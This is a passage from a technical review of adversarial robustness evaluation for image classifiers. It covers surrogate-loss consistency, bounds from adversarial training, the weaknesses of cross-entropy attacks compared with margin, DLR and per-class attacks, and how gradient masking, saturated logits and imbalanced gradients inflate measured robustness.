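A third bound covers absolutely continuous data whenever the optimal classifier is unique, even if some attacked inputs are almost equally likely to have either label. It applies to the bell curves with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With logistic loss, however, the bound stays above 100% until the excess loss is well below one millionth, and few training runs could show that the excess loss is that small. The bound still implies that the error converges, but it gets weaker as $\varepsilon$ approaches half the distance between the centres, where consistency fails.

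### Why calibration is not enough

Without an adversary, calibration and consistency are equivalent because the score at one input does not constrain the score at another. An adversary removes this independence. In the cat-and-ship example, a model can classify either picture robustly on its own, so the lowest adversarial error for each is zero. The lowest error for the pair is 50%, because the midpoint between them can have only one prediction. This minimisability gap of 50 points arises even when the class of models contains every function.

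Two papers disagree about whether calibrated losses are also consistent in the adversarial setting. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied linear classifiers under attack, showed that convex losses are not calibrated for them, and proposed non-convex losses that are. They concluded that these losses were also consistent for linear classifiers. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, accept the calibration results, apart from small differences in definition, but reject the conclusion about consistency. They report a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous surrogate is consistent in the adversarial setting. In their simulations, many calibrated losses were not consistent.

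This is compatible with the positive result for the ρ-margin loss, even though that loss is continuous, because the two results use different standards of comparison. Awasthi and colleagues define consistency relative to the best model in a given class, such as linear classifiers with weights of a fixed total length, whereas Frank and Niles-Weed allow any measurable function. Awasthi and colleagues also show that, under general conditions, the ρ-margin loss is consistent for several classes of models if the class contains a model that attains the minimum surrogate risk.

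Meunier and colleagues object to a definition that both sides share, which counts a score of exactly zero as an error on both labels. For a single input whose labels split evenly, a score of zero minimises every convex loss, yet this definition gives it an error of 100%, while any other score has an error of 50%. Convex losses would then be inconsistent even without an adversary, contrary to the classical theorem. The objection seems right for studies of consistency, but convex losses still fail in the ball example under either definition, because none of the scores there is zero.

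Awasthi and colleagues extend the finding that convex losses are not calibrated. They show that, under general assumptions, worst-case convex losses are not calibrated for generalised linear models or for neural networks with one hidden layer. Robey and colleagues misread the dispute when they describe it as a challenge to that finding. Zhong adds that, under mild assumptions about the class of models, neither worst-case convex losses nor the worst-case sigmoid loss has any non-trivial $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound. Restricting the class of models therefore does not restore a guarantee that holds for all data, though these results leave room for guarantees on particular distributions.

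### Does adversarial training void all guarantees?

Robey and colleagues object to surrogate-based attacks, and they extend this objection to adversarial training, whose inner step is such an attack. They argue that replacing the error with a surrogate in that step "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained model.

One guarantee does survive, provided that the inner maximum is exact. It takes three steps.

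1. If the model misclassifies an altered input, some other class has a logit at least as high as the correct one. The correct class's probability is then at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$. This is true for any number of classes.
2. If the threat set around an image contains such an input, the highest cross-entropy in the threat set is therefore also at least $\ln 2$, whether or not that input is the one where the maximum occurs.
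3. Averaging over images gives

$$\text{adversarial error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\,\text{cross-entropy}(x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Frank uses the two-class version of this inequality in her proof for the zero-error case. The inequality holds for every model and every distribution, so it doesn't require consistency or a rich class of models. Robey and colleagues state a weaker inequality, which limits only the error at the input that maximises the loss. But a suitably scaled cross-entropy is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss at every permitted input, so its maximum over those inputs bounds the worst-case 0-1 loss.

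The ball example does not contradict this. Every model there has an average worst-case loss of at least $\ln 2$, so the bound is at least 100% and therefore uninformative. The bound is also nearly exact for the model with the dip, at 100.7% when $n = 100$, compared with a true adversarial error of 100%.

A bound that promises nothing is the usual outcome away from the ball as well. The following four ten-class models are invented, with the same worst-case cross-entropy for all images in each group:

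| Model | Adversarial error | Worst-case cross-entropy, images with an error in reach | Other images | Average | Bound on adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.069 | 10% |
| B | 25% | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.525 | 76% |
| C | 50% | 2.0 | 0.40 | 1.200 | 173% |
| D | 0% | none | 0.80 | 0.800 | 115% |

The guarantee is useful for model A, where it shows that at least 90% of images are safe from every permitted change. It is weak for B and vacuous for C and D, even though D makes no errors. D always ranks the correct class first, with a probability of at least 0.45, but with ten classes its cross-entropy can still exceed $\ln 2$.

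Confident mistakes also inflate the average. If the correct class has a probability of 0.0001 under the worst change, that image adds 9.2 to the total loss, equivalent to 13 errors in the bound. A tester who knew each image's exact worst-case cross-entropy could avoid this by measuring the share of images for which it reaches $\ln 2$, instead of averaging. This share cannot exceed 100%, and it gives the correct 50% for model C, but it still gives 100% for model D.

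AutoAttack found errors on an average of 46.56% of images across the 98 RobustBench models, so their average worst-case cross-entropy must be at least 0.32. For a model with that error rate, the bound can fall below 100% only if the worst-case loss on the images with errors averages less than 1.49, even with zero loss on all the others. A loss of 1.49 corresponds to a probability of 0.23 for the correct class. Strong attacks often push that probability lower, so the bound is probably vacuous for a typical model on the leaderboard.

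The other weakness is that the guarantee can fail if the maximum loss is underestimated. PGD returns the loss at one permitted input, which can be far below the maximum. Suppose that model C's gradients are misleading, so PGD returns a version of every image with a cross-entropy of 0.05. Dividing by $\ln 2$ gives 7%, but the adversarial error is still 50%. The 7% is a valid limit only on the errors among the inputs that PGD returned (R4 in the chain of Xia and colleagues), which the tester can count directly. PGD can't provide a limit on the errors in the whole threat set, because that requires either the true maximum loss or a proven upper limit on it.

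Robey and colleagues are therefore right about adversarial training as engineers practise it, with PGD in the inner step, but wrong about the exact problem that it approximates. In their own proposal, the attacker minimises the margin while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. If the attacker finds the exact minimum, the cross-entropy at that input divided by $\ln 2$ also bounds the adversarial error. This bound is never looser than the standard one, since the cross-entropy at one permitted input cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. The proposal thus tightens an existing guarantee, but it depends just as much on an exact search.

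## Why can an attack raise the loss and still miss a misclassification?

An attack that found the exact maximum of cross-entropy around every image would still miss some errors, because for some images the model correctly classifies the altered version with the highest loss but misclassifies another permitted version. This is E2 in the chain of risks that Xia and colleagues describe.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, and with three or more classes that probability does not determine the prediction. With ten classes, a model can classify an input correctly when the correct class has a probability of 0.11, if the others have about 0.1 each, and misclassify it when the correct class has 0.49, if another class has 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the correct prediction and 0.71 for the error, so an attack that maximises it would choose the input that the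 model still classifies correctly. Robey and colleagues use a similar pair to show that the difference between the two losses grows without limit as the number of classes increases.

Le and colleagues work out the full ranges of cross-entropy for correct predictions and misclassifications. With $K$ classes, the loss for a correct prediction ranges from 0 up to $\ln K$, which it approaches when all the classes nearly tie. The loss for a misclassification can be as low as $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when the correct class ties with one rival and the others have almost no probability. Since $\ln K$ is 2.30 for ten classes, 4.61 for a hundred and 6.91 for a thousand, the ranges overlap more as classes are added. With two classes, they meet at $\ln 2$ without overlapping.

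The margin limits the cross-entropy without fixing it. If the margin is $m$, the strongest rival's logit is exactly $m$ below the correct one and every other logit is at least that far below, so

$$\ln(1+e^{-m}) \;\le\; \text{cross-entropy} \;\le\; \ln\big(1+(K-1)e^{-m}\big).$$

With two classes, the two limits are equal, so E2 is zero. With ten classes and a margin of 1, cross-entropy can range from 0.31 to 1.46. A correct prediction with a fairly comfortable margin can therefore have twice the loss of a narrow misclassification.

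E2 can affect only images whose highest cross-entropy in the threat set is between $\ln 2$ and $\ln K$. For CIFAR-10, this means the correct class has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 at the input with the highest loss. If the highest cross-entropy is above $\ln K$, the model misclassifies the input where it occurs. If it is below $\ln 2$, no permitted change causes an error.

### A three-class example

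Xia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single-layer network that takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and computes three logits:

$$z_0 = 0.2x_0 + 0.8x_1, \qquad z_1 = 0.9x_0 + 0.4x_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.3x_0 + 0.9x_1.$$

In this example, an attacker can move each coordinate of the input (−0.8, 0.7), whose correct label is 0, by up to 0.1. The permitted inputs form a square. When the network is linear, cross-entropy is a convex function of the input, so its maximum over the square is at a corner.

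| Input | Logits | Margin | Probability of class 0 | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, 0.7), unaltered | 0.40, −0.44, 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.413 | 0.884 | 0 |
| (−0.7, 0.6) | 0.34, −0.39, 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.905 | 0 |
| (−0.7, 0.8) | 0.50, −0.31, 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.407 | 0.898 | 2 |
| (−0.9, 0.6) | 0.30, −0.57, 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.419 | 0.871 | 0 |
| (−0.9, 0.8) | 0.46, −0.49, 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.421 | 0.866 | 0 |

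Cross-entropy peaks at (−0.7, 0.6), where the prediction is still correct. The error at (−0.7, 0.8) has a slightly lower loss.

PGD misses the misclassification because of class 1, which the model never predicts anywhere in the square. The model predicts class 2 when $z_2 - z_0 = 0.1(x_0 + x_1)$ is positive, so the attacker should raise both coordinates. But $z_1 - z_0 = 0.7x_0 - 0.4x_1$, so raising $x_1$ also takes probability away from class 1. Class 0 gets part of that probability, and the net effect is to lower the cross-entropy throughout the square. PGD therefore lowers $x_1$ and ends at (−0.7, 0.6) wherever it starts, and a longer search would end there too.

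The two losses differ by only 0.007 here. Robey and colleagues give an example with a wider gap, in which the logits are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, the first class is correct, and the attacker can move the input (0, −1) by a distance of up to 0.8. Changing $x_1$ raises one wrong logit and lowers the other by the same amount. Cross-entropy is highest when $x_1$ stays at 0 and the input moves to (0, −0.2). The logits there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the model is still correct, with a cross-entropy of 0.97. If the attacker instead targets the third class and moves the input diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), the logits become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The model now misclassifies the input, but the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.92.

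### Gradient traps

Xia and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a trained network. They ran cross-entropy PGD on VGG-16, a convolutional network they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and recorded how much each attack raised the loss. Successful attacks mostly raised it more than failed ones, but some failed attacks raised it at least as much as some successful ones.

That overlap alone is weak evidence of E2, because it would also appear with two classes. A confidently classified image can lose most of its margin and still be classified correctly, even though its loss has risen a lot, while an image near the boundary needs only a small change to be misclassified.

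The ten failed attacks with the largest rises in loss are more informative. In these, the correct class lost probability to several other classes, but none became dominant. Xia and colleagues call this a gradient trap. Following the gradients raises the loss but leads to a region where the prediction stays the same. With gradient masking, by contrast, the gradients give the search no useful direction.

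Ten extreme cases don't show how common gradient traps are. Scattered probabilities also don't prove that the attack missed anything, since the model may have been robust to every permitted change of those images. Xia and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy after adding other losses, which is better evidence that the attack missed some errors it could have found, though the same caveat about extra attempts applies.

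### A separate search for each wrong class

The remedy is to maximise a quantity whose sign matches the prediction. For a wrong class $j$, the negative margin is $z_j - z_y$, the logit of $j$ minus the logit of the correct class $y$. It is positive exactly when $j$ outscores the correct class. Robey and colleagues consider the largest negative margin over all wrong classes and all permitted changes:

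$$(j^*, \delta^*) \in \arg\max_{j \ne y,\; \delta \in S}\; \big[z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big].$$

Their Proposition 1 states that, if ties count as correct, the model misclassifies $x+\delta^*$ when this maximum is positive, and no permitted change causes an error when it is zero or negative. A positive maximum means that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one at $x+\delta^*$. Conversely, if a permitted change causes an error, some wrong class scores higher than the correct one at the changed input. Its negative margin is therefore positive, and so is the maximum.

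The proposition holds for every classifier and any number of classes. It removes E2, because the exact maximiser causes a misclassification whenever one is possible. It does not remove E3, because maximising the difference between two logits in a deep network is a non-convex problem, and a gradient search can stop at a local maximum. Robey and colleagues write that the attacker can now maximise the classification error "directly using first-order optimization methods". These methods can be applied to the objective, but the proposition does not guarantee that they reach its maximum.

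The ordinary margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, has the same maximum and so is also free of E2. It is split by class to make the search easier. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain this with a three-class linear classifier whose input is a single number. Moving the input to the right raises the logit of one wrong class, which never overtakes the correct one within the threat set. Moving it to the left raises the logit of the other wrong class until it exceeds the correct one. PGD on the margin loss increases whichever wrong logit is higher at the starting point, so with a random start it goes the wrong way half the time, and two restarts succeed with a probability of 75%. A search that targets the second wrong class always succeeds.

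Gowal and colleagues' attack, MultiTargeted, targets a different wrong class in each restart. They proved that if the network is linear over a convex threat set, one run per wrong class finds the largest negative margin. They also drew a million random three-class linear classifiers and attacked the inputs that could be misclassified. MultiTargeted always found a misclassification, while margin-loss PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, or 92.39% when only one wrong class was reachable. Ordinary PGD is at a greater disadvantage when few wrong classes are reachable, as would be the case for a good classifier.

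There is no such proof for non-linear networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better. Robey and colleagues present Proposition 1 as an extension of the linear result to arbitrary networks, but it only establishes what follows once the maximum has been reached. It does not guarantee that a gradient search will reach the maximum, as the linear theorem does.

Robey and colleagues' own attack is called BETA, for "best targeted attack". It works as follows:

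1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class $j$.
2. Repeatedly change each perturbation to raise $z_j - z_y$, and project it back into the threat set after every step.
3. Return the perturbation with the highest negative margin.

This attack is very close to MultiTargeted, apart from the choice of optimiser and the order in which the searches run. Both attacks take a lot of computation when there are many classes, since a full round takes nine searches on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues reduce the computation by targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. On three ImageNet models, targeting two classes was enough to beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation.

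### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, proposed another loss for attacks, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The numerator is the margin. The terms $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. The loss is between −1 and 0 for a correct prediction and positive for an error, so, like the margin loss, it has no E2. In the three-class example, it is −0.014 at (−0.7, 0.6), where cross-entropy peaks, and 0.012 at the misclassified point.

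Dividing by a difference of logits makes the loss independent of their scale. The cat picture with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 has a DLR of −0.17, and multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it unchanged but reduces cross-entropy from 0.50 to about $10^{-22}$. Very large logits can therefore greatly weaken a cross-entropy attack without making the network more robust. The denominator also directs the attack towards inputs where the correct class and one other class are nearly tied and both are well ahead of the third, because the prediction is easier to change there.

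Croce and Hein also define a targeted version for a chosen wrong class $t$. It replaces the numerator with $z_y - z_t$ and the denominator with $z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2$. The denominator has to change because the old one would equal the new numerator whenever the image was correctly classified and the target ranked third, so the loss would be constant at −1 and its gradient would be zero.

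### How many errors do cross-entropy attacks miss?

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Le and colleagues report results for several attacks on one ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, for each of three datasets. The attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes), and by up to 4/255 on ImageNet. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the minimum-margin attack optimises a margin-based objective. The figures are percentages of test images that the model classified correctly.

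| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.59 | 65.45 | 52.92 |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 58.39 | 33.55 | 29.36 |
| APGD with DLR | 57.61 | 28.85 | 27.34 |
| Minimum-margin attack | 56.01 | 27.90 | 25.66 |
| AutoAttack | 55.54 | 27.68 | 25.26 |

The cross-entropy attack overstates robust accuracy by at least 2.9 points on CIFAR-10, 5.9 on CIFAR-100 (587 of the 10,000 test images) and 4.1 on ImageNet. The minimum-margin attack closes 84% to 96% of the gap to AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-10 it took 2 minutes, compared with 104 for AutoAttack.

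The gap is wider on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but narrower on ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100. So it does not consistently grow with the number of classes across these three datasets, even though more classes mean more overlap between correct and wrong predictions. The three networks also differ in training and threat set, and one model per dataset is too few to separate these influences.

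BETA comes closer still to AutoAttack. On nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, Robey and colleagues measured robust accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's. BETA used 30 steps per class and a single start, and ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack. But AutoAttack's class-by-class component, limited to the same 30 steps, did at least as well as BETA on all nine models. These results are good evidence for searching class by class, but they give no reason to prefer BETA's version.

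That comparison leaves out cross-entropy attacks, but Robey and colleagues compared one, PGD, with BETA on ResNet-18 networks that they trained with four standard methods. At each network's best checkpoint, ten-step BETA left accuracy 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than forty-step PGD did. The loss isn't the only difference, because BETA's ten steps for each of nine classes amount to 90 gradient computations, against 40 for PGD. At the last checkpoint of the PGD-trained network, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 39.45%, while BETA reduced it to 40.21%. BETA's objective has no E2, so the errors it missed must be due to its search.

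Gowal and colleagues found smaller differences when they gave MultiTargeted and ordinary PGD equal computation and tuned PGD for each model, including its choice of loss. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.51% under PGD and 44.05% under MultiTargeted. On another CIFAR-10 network, it was 53.70% under PGD and 53.07% under MultiTargeted. PGD was the stronger attack on the MNIST network, where robust accuracy was 88.21% under PGD and 88.43% under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST network being much less linear around test images than the CIFAR-10 networks. In their experience, cross-entropy and the margin loss perform about equally well on most models.

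Even a modest change in the attack can affect a comparison between models. On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 with added denoising layers looked more robust than a standard ResNet-152 under ordinary PGD, but the two looked equally robust under MultiTargeted.

### Why these gaps mix two kinds of error

The gap between a cross-entropy attack and AutoAttack includes part of E3 as well as E2. AutoAttack uses other search methods and makes more attempts, so it finds some errors, which belong to E3, that a cross-entropy attack missed only because its search stopped early.

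Xia, Li and Li (2021), in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, removed part of this difficulty by changing the loss and keeping the optimiser fixed. They ran 100 steps of PGD on ten adversarially trained models, once with cross-entropy and once with a margin-based loss. Robust accuracy was lower with the margin-based loss on every model, by 0.04 to 4.85 points and by 1.8 points on average.

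Even these differences mix E2 with E3, because a new loss changes both. The loss determines where the maximum lies and, as Xia, Li and Li point out, also shapes the slope that the optimiser has to climb.

Their results for DLR show how large the second effect can be. On one CIFAR-10 model, APGD reduced accuracy to 56.05% with DLR and to 53.89% with cross-entropy, even though cross-entropy has the wrong maximum. DLR has no E2, so the DLR search must have missed misclassifications on at least 2.16% of the images.

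Xia, Li and Li then used a program to design losses. The program represented each loss as a formula, bred new formulas from those that found the most errors in a ten-step attack on 1,000 images, and repeated this for 50 generations. On each model, the best formulas lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points more than the best hand-designed loss did. The hand-designed losses included the margin-based one, which has no E2 to remove, so this improvement must come from a better search.

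One of the formulas, once simplified, doesn't contain the correct label. It divides each class's probability by the highest one, multiplies the result by ten, exponentiates it and sums over all classes. The total is greatest when every class ties, which is a poor description of a misclassification. The formula presumably works because an image that starts out correctly classified has to approach a decision boundary to reach a tie.

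An attack can also find more misclassifications by using more than one loss. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the attack switches from one loss to another during a single run of PGD. The margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average, but on some models it found fewer errors than cross-entropy. Combining the two lowered measured robust accuracy by about one point on average compared with single-loss attacks. The margin loss is highest at a misclassified point whenever one exists, while cross-entropy can be highest at a correctly classified point, so adding cross-entropy must have helped by improving the search rather than the objective.

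The gap can also understate E2, because an attack may pass through an error on its way to a correctly classified maximum. In the three-class example, errors fill one eighth of the permitted square, so a random starting point has a 12.5% chance of being misclassified. With twenty restarts, the chance that at least one start is misclassified is 93%. If the tester checks every input along the way, the attack will probably succeed, even though cross-entropy then leads every run to a correct prediction. Random starts are much less likely to hit an error in an image with thousands of pixel values, but a search can still pass through one.

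A tester can distinguish some of the cases when a cross-entropy attack fails on an image but another attack finds an error there. If the cross-entropy is higher at that error than where the first attack stopped, the first attack's search failed to reach the maximum. If it is lower, E2 is a possible explanation, but the maximum may still be at another error that neither attack found.

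## How can training make a model look robust to the test?

Adversarial training lowers the loss on whichever altered image the attack returns. The loss can fall because the model learns to classify every permitted version of the image correctly, which is what the engineer wants, or because its gradients change so that the attack stops at a harmless version and misses the harmful ones that remain. The training loss may fall equally far in both cases, and a tester who later runs a similar attack will see a higher score in both. The second case is called gradient masking, and it increases E3, the error from imperfect search.

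### Training on a one-step attack

Robey and colleagues give a clear example in a table that they use mainly to compare training methods. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered by the single-step fast gradient sign method. They then tested both the saved copy of the network that did best on held-out images during training and the last one saved.

| Test | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
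|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 81.96% | 75.43% |
| One-step attack | 94.26% | 94.22% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 42.66% | 1.62% |
| APGD | 41.56% | 0.00% |

The one-step scores are higher than the accuracy on unaltered images. An attack is allowed to leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, and an attack that raises accuracy is far from the worst case. At the last checkpoint, the one-step attack changed the model's prediction from wrong to right on at least 18.8% of the test images.

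The likely reason is that the attack's direction depends on the true label, so the alteration contains information about the label that a network can learn to use. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Kurakin and others on such learnable patterns in simple attacks.

The two checkpoints also show that accuracy against the training attack can miss a large loss of robustness. Between them, accuracy against 40 steps of PGD fell by 41 points, while accuracy against the one-step attack changed by 0.04. The best checkpoint was robust to PGD, since its 42.66% accuracy is about three points below the 45.91% that Robey and colleagues measured for a network trained on ten-step PGD.

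One-step training doesn't always end this way. Uesato and colleagues cite a finding by Tramèr and others that one-step training masks gradients unless the attack starts from a random point. "Fast adversarial training", a later method, uses a one-step attack with a random start. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, list a CIFAR-10 network trained this way that scores 45.75% against 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD and 43.21% against the strongest attacks on record, which is an ordinary gap.

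### Saturated cross-entropy

Training can also leave the loss so flat that the attack has almost no gradient to follow. With two classes and a margin of $m$, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is the gradient of $-m$ multiplied by $1/(1+e^m)$. This factor is 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about $2\times10^{-9}$ at 20 and about $2\times10^{-22}$ at 50.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic the gradient's small size would not matter. But computers can round a pixel's tiny gradient to zero, which has no sign, and PGD then leaves that pixel unchanged.

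Rounding removes the gradient in two stages. Programs usually compute the gradient as a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, where each wrong class is weighted by its probability and the correct class by its probability minus 1. In single precision (32 bits per number), the largest number below 1 is about $1 - 6\times10^{-8}$. At a margin of 20, the correct class's probability is closer to 1 than that, so it rounds to 1 and its weight becomes exactly zero. The computer can still store the wrong class's weight, because it is a separate small number. The gradient therefore still directs the attack to raise the wrong logit, but no longer to lower the correct one. At much higher margins, the wrong class's weight rounds to zero too, and the attack stops. Yu and Xu put this second threshold at a margin of about 16.6 in half precision (16 bits), 103 in single precision and 744 in double precision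 (64 bits).

| Margin | Factor | Half precision | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | Both terms survive | Both survive | Both survive |
| 20 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | Neither | Wrong class only | Both survive |
| 50 | $1.9\times10^{-22}$ | Neither | Wrong class only | Wrong class only |

A margin of 50 thus distorts a single-precision attack without stopping it, but some defences produce much larger margins. Yu and Xu examined a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method called neural level sets, whose margins run into the thousands. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly and 79.12% after 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. When they kept the search settings and changed only the loss, accuracy fell to 45.10% with DLR and to 40.07% with the margin loss, which removed 39 points of apparent robustness. Neither loss uses exponentials, so neither saturates.

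### Rescaled logits

Ordinary training pushes towards large margins because cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, even after the model classifies every training image correctly. In the earlier cat-picture example, scaling up the logits shrank cross-entropy but left DLR unchanged. Multiplying the logits by a thousand would raise that picture's margin to 500, where the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero in single precision. The gradient of the margin loss would be a thousand times larger but have the same signs, so PGD on that loss would take the same steps as before.

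Shrinking the logits weakens a cross-entropy attack as well, for another reason. If $c$ is the factor that multiplies the logits and $p_i^{(c)}$ are the probabilities after rescaling, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x\,\text{cross-entropy} = c\sum_{i\neq y} p_i^{(c)}\,\nabla_x(z_i - z_y).$$

When $c$ is large, nearly all the weight goes to the wrong class with the highest logit, and the attack resembles one on the margin loss until rounding stops it. When $c$ is close to zero, every class has almost the same probability, so the attack pushes up all the wrong logits at once, including those that cannot overtake the correct one.

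Training with "hypersphere embedding", which normalises the features and weights that produce the logits, probably makes a network look more robust than it is. The gap between the network's two highest logits is below 1 on the images that Yu and Xu plotted. Its accuracy was 61.43% under attack with cross-entropy, 56.21% with DLR and 55.35% with the margin loss, and the lowest recorded accuracy is 53.74%. Much of the difference between these accuracies may be E2, the error from the choice of loss, because the attack had a usable gradient but was optimising the wrong objective.

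The remedy is to fix the scale of the logits before computing the loss. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu divided the logits by the margin before applying the softmax. Yu and Xu divided them by the gap between the two highest logits, which they treated as a constant when computing the gradient, so the rescaled gap is always about 1. Yu and Xu's attack reduced accuracy to 40.06% on the level-sets network and 53.85% on the hypersphere network, within 0.3 percentage points of the lowest known accuracy for each.

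Yu and Xu also blame rounding for part of the weakness of cross-entropy attacks on models with ordinary margins, but their evidence is doubtful. On one such model, with margins below 10, moving from 16-bit to 64-bit arithmetic barely changed PGD's result, although higher precision should help if rounding is the obstacle. They conclude that higher precision is not a practical cure, but a simpler explanation is that fixing the scale changes how the loss divides its weight among the wrong classes.

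Extreme saturation seems to be uncommon in published defences. Yu and Xu tested 19 CIFAR-10 models with pixel changes of up to 8/255, and on 17 of them cross-entropy PGD came within 5.4 points of the lowest known accuracy. The gap was 7.7 points for the hypersphere network and 39.4 for the level-sets network. The 19 models are not a random sample, and most come from a leaderboard whose entries had already been tested with AutoAttack.

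### Imbalanced gradients

Switching to the margin loss avoids saturation, but the margin loss can also mislead an attack. An attack can increase this loss by raising the highest wrong logit or lowering the correct one, and these may require opposite changes to the same pixel. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes cases where one term's gradient is so much larger that it alone determines the attack's direction.

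They illustrate it with an input that is a single number. The input starts at 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 either way. The following values are invented to fit their description. The correct logit falls steeply around 0 and is flat elsewhere, while the wrong logit rises gently towards the left.

| Input | Correct logit | Wrong logit | Wrong minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
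| −0.25 | 2.5 | 1.725 | −0.775 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.475 | −0.025 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 |

At 0 the correct logit has a slope of −2 and the wrong logit a slope of −0.5, so the margin loss has a slope of +1.5 and the attack moves right. It stops near 0.25, where the prediction is still just correct. The error is at the far left, and an attack that only raised the wrong logit would have gone there directly. The margin loss is highest at the error, so only the search failed. A random start to the left of −0.25 would also succeed here, but in an image the two terms can conflict at thousands of pixel values at once.

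Ma and colleagues checked whether this happens in real networks by attacking each term of the margin loss separately. On a network with standard adversarial training, raising the wrong logit alone found fewer errors than using the full margin loss, as expected of an attack that uses half the information. It found more errors on four other defences. For one of these, trained by adversarial interpolation, they show an image whose margin loss stays flat along the gradient that lowers the correct logit but rises sharply in the opposite direction. The attack can succeed on that image by raising the correct logit, because a wrong logit rises even faster.

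Margin Decomposition, an attack by Ma and colleagues, starts by optimising only one of the margin loss's two terms, then switches to the full loss. The term it starts with alternates from one restart to the next. They tested the attack on 17 defences, all variants of adversarial training. On six of them, it lowered accuracy over two points further than the best single attack they compared it with. That drop is much smaller than the one in the level-sets case, but it adds to what good attacks had already found. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as a major cause. This common technique trains a model to give the correct class slightly less than full probability and to share the rest among the other classes. Engineers usually adopt it to curb overconfidence and have no reason to expect it to affect a robustness test.

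The *LAFEAT* study got around the same kind of defence in a different way. Yu and colleagues attached a small classifier to an intermediate layer of each of seven defended networks, including the level-sets network and the one trained by adversarial interpolation. They left the networks themselves unchanged and ran PGD on the small classifier's loss. The altered images often fooled the complete networks as well, even though those networks had resisted PGD on their final output. This proves that the errors could be found, but not which mechanism had hidden them, since saturation, imbalance and other irregularities in the later layers would all give the same result.

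### Components that block or randomise the gradient

Several early defences made the gradient useless by putting an extra component in front of the classifier. JPEG compression, for example, rounds its values, so a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the output. As Uesato and colleagues point out, anyone can make a network non-differentiable by replacing its output probabilities with a hard choice of one class, but this doesn't remove any errors.

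In 2018 they re-tested five defences. Where they could not use the gradient, they estimated slopes with a method called SPSA:

1. Choose a random direction in which every pixel value goes either up or down by the same small amount.
2. Run the model on the image moved slightly in that direction and on the image moved slightly the opposite way.
3. Use the difference between the two losses to estimate the slope along that direction.
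4. Average the estimates from many random directions, take a step, and project back into the threat set.

SPSA needs only the model's outputs, so it works whatever components the model contains, but it has to run the model far more times than PGD does. The results below are for pixel changes of up to 8 on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 on ImageNet, both on the 255 scale.

| Defence | Dataset | Obstacle to a gradient attack | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy after the re-test |
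|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | Rounding | 15% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing gradients | 75% | Below 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 36% | About 1% |
| Trained denoiser | ImageNet | None | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None known | 47% | Just under 47% |

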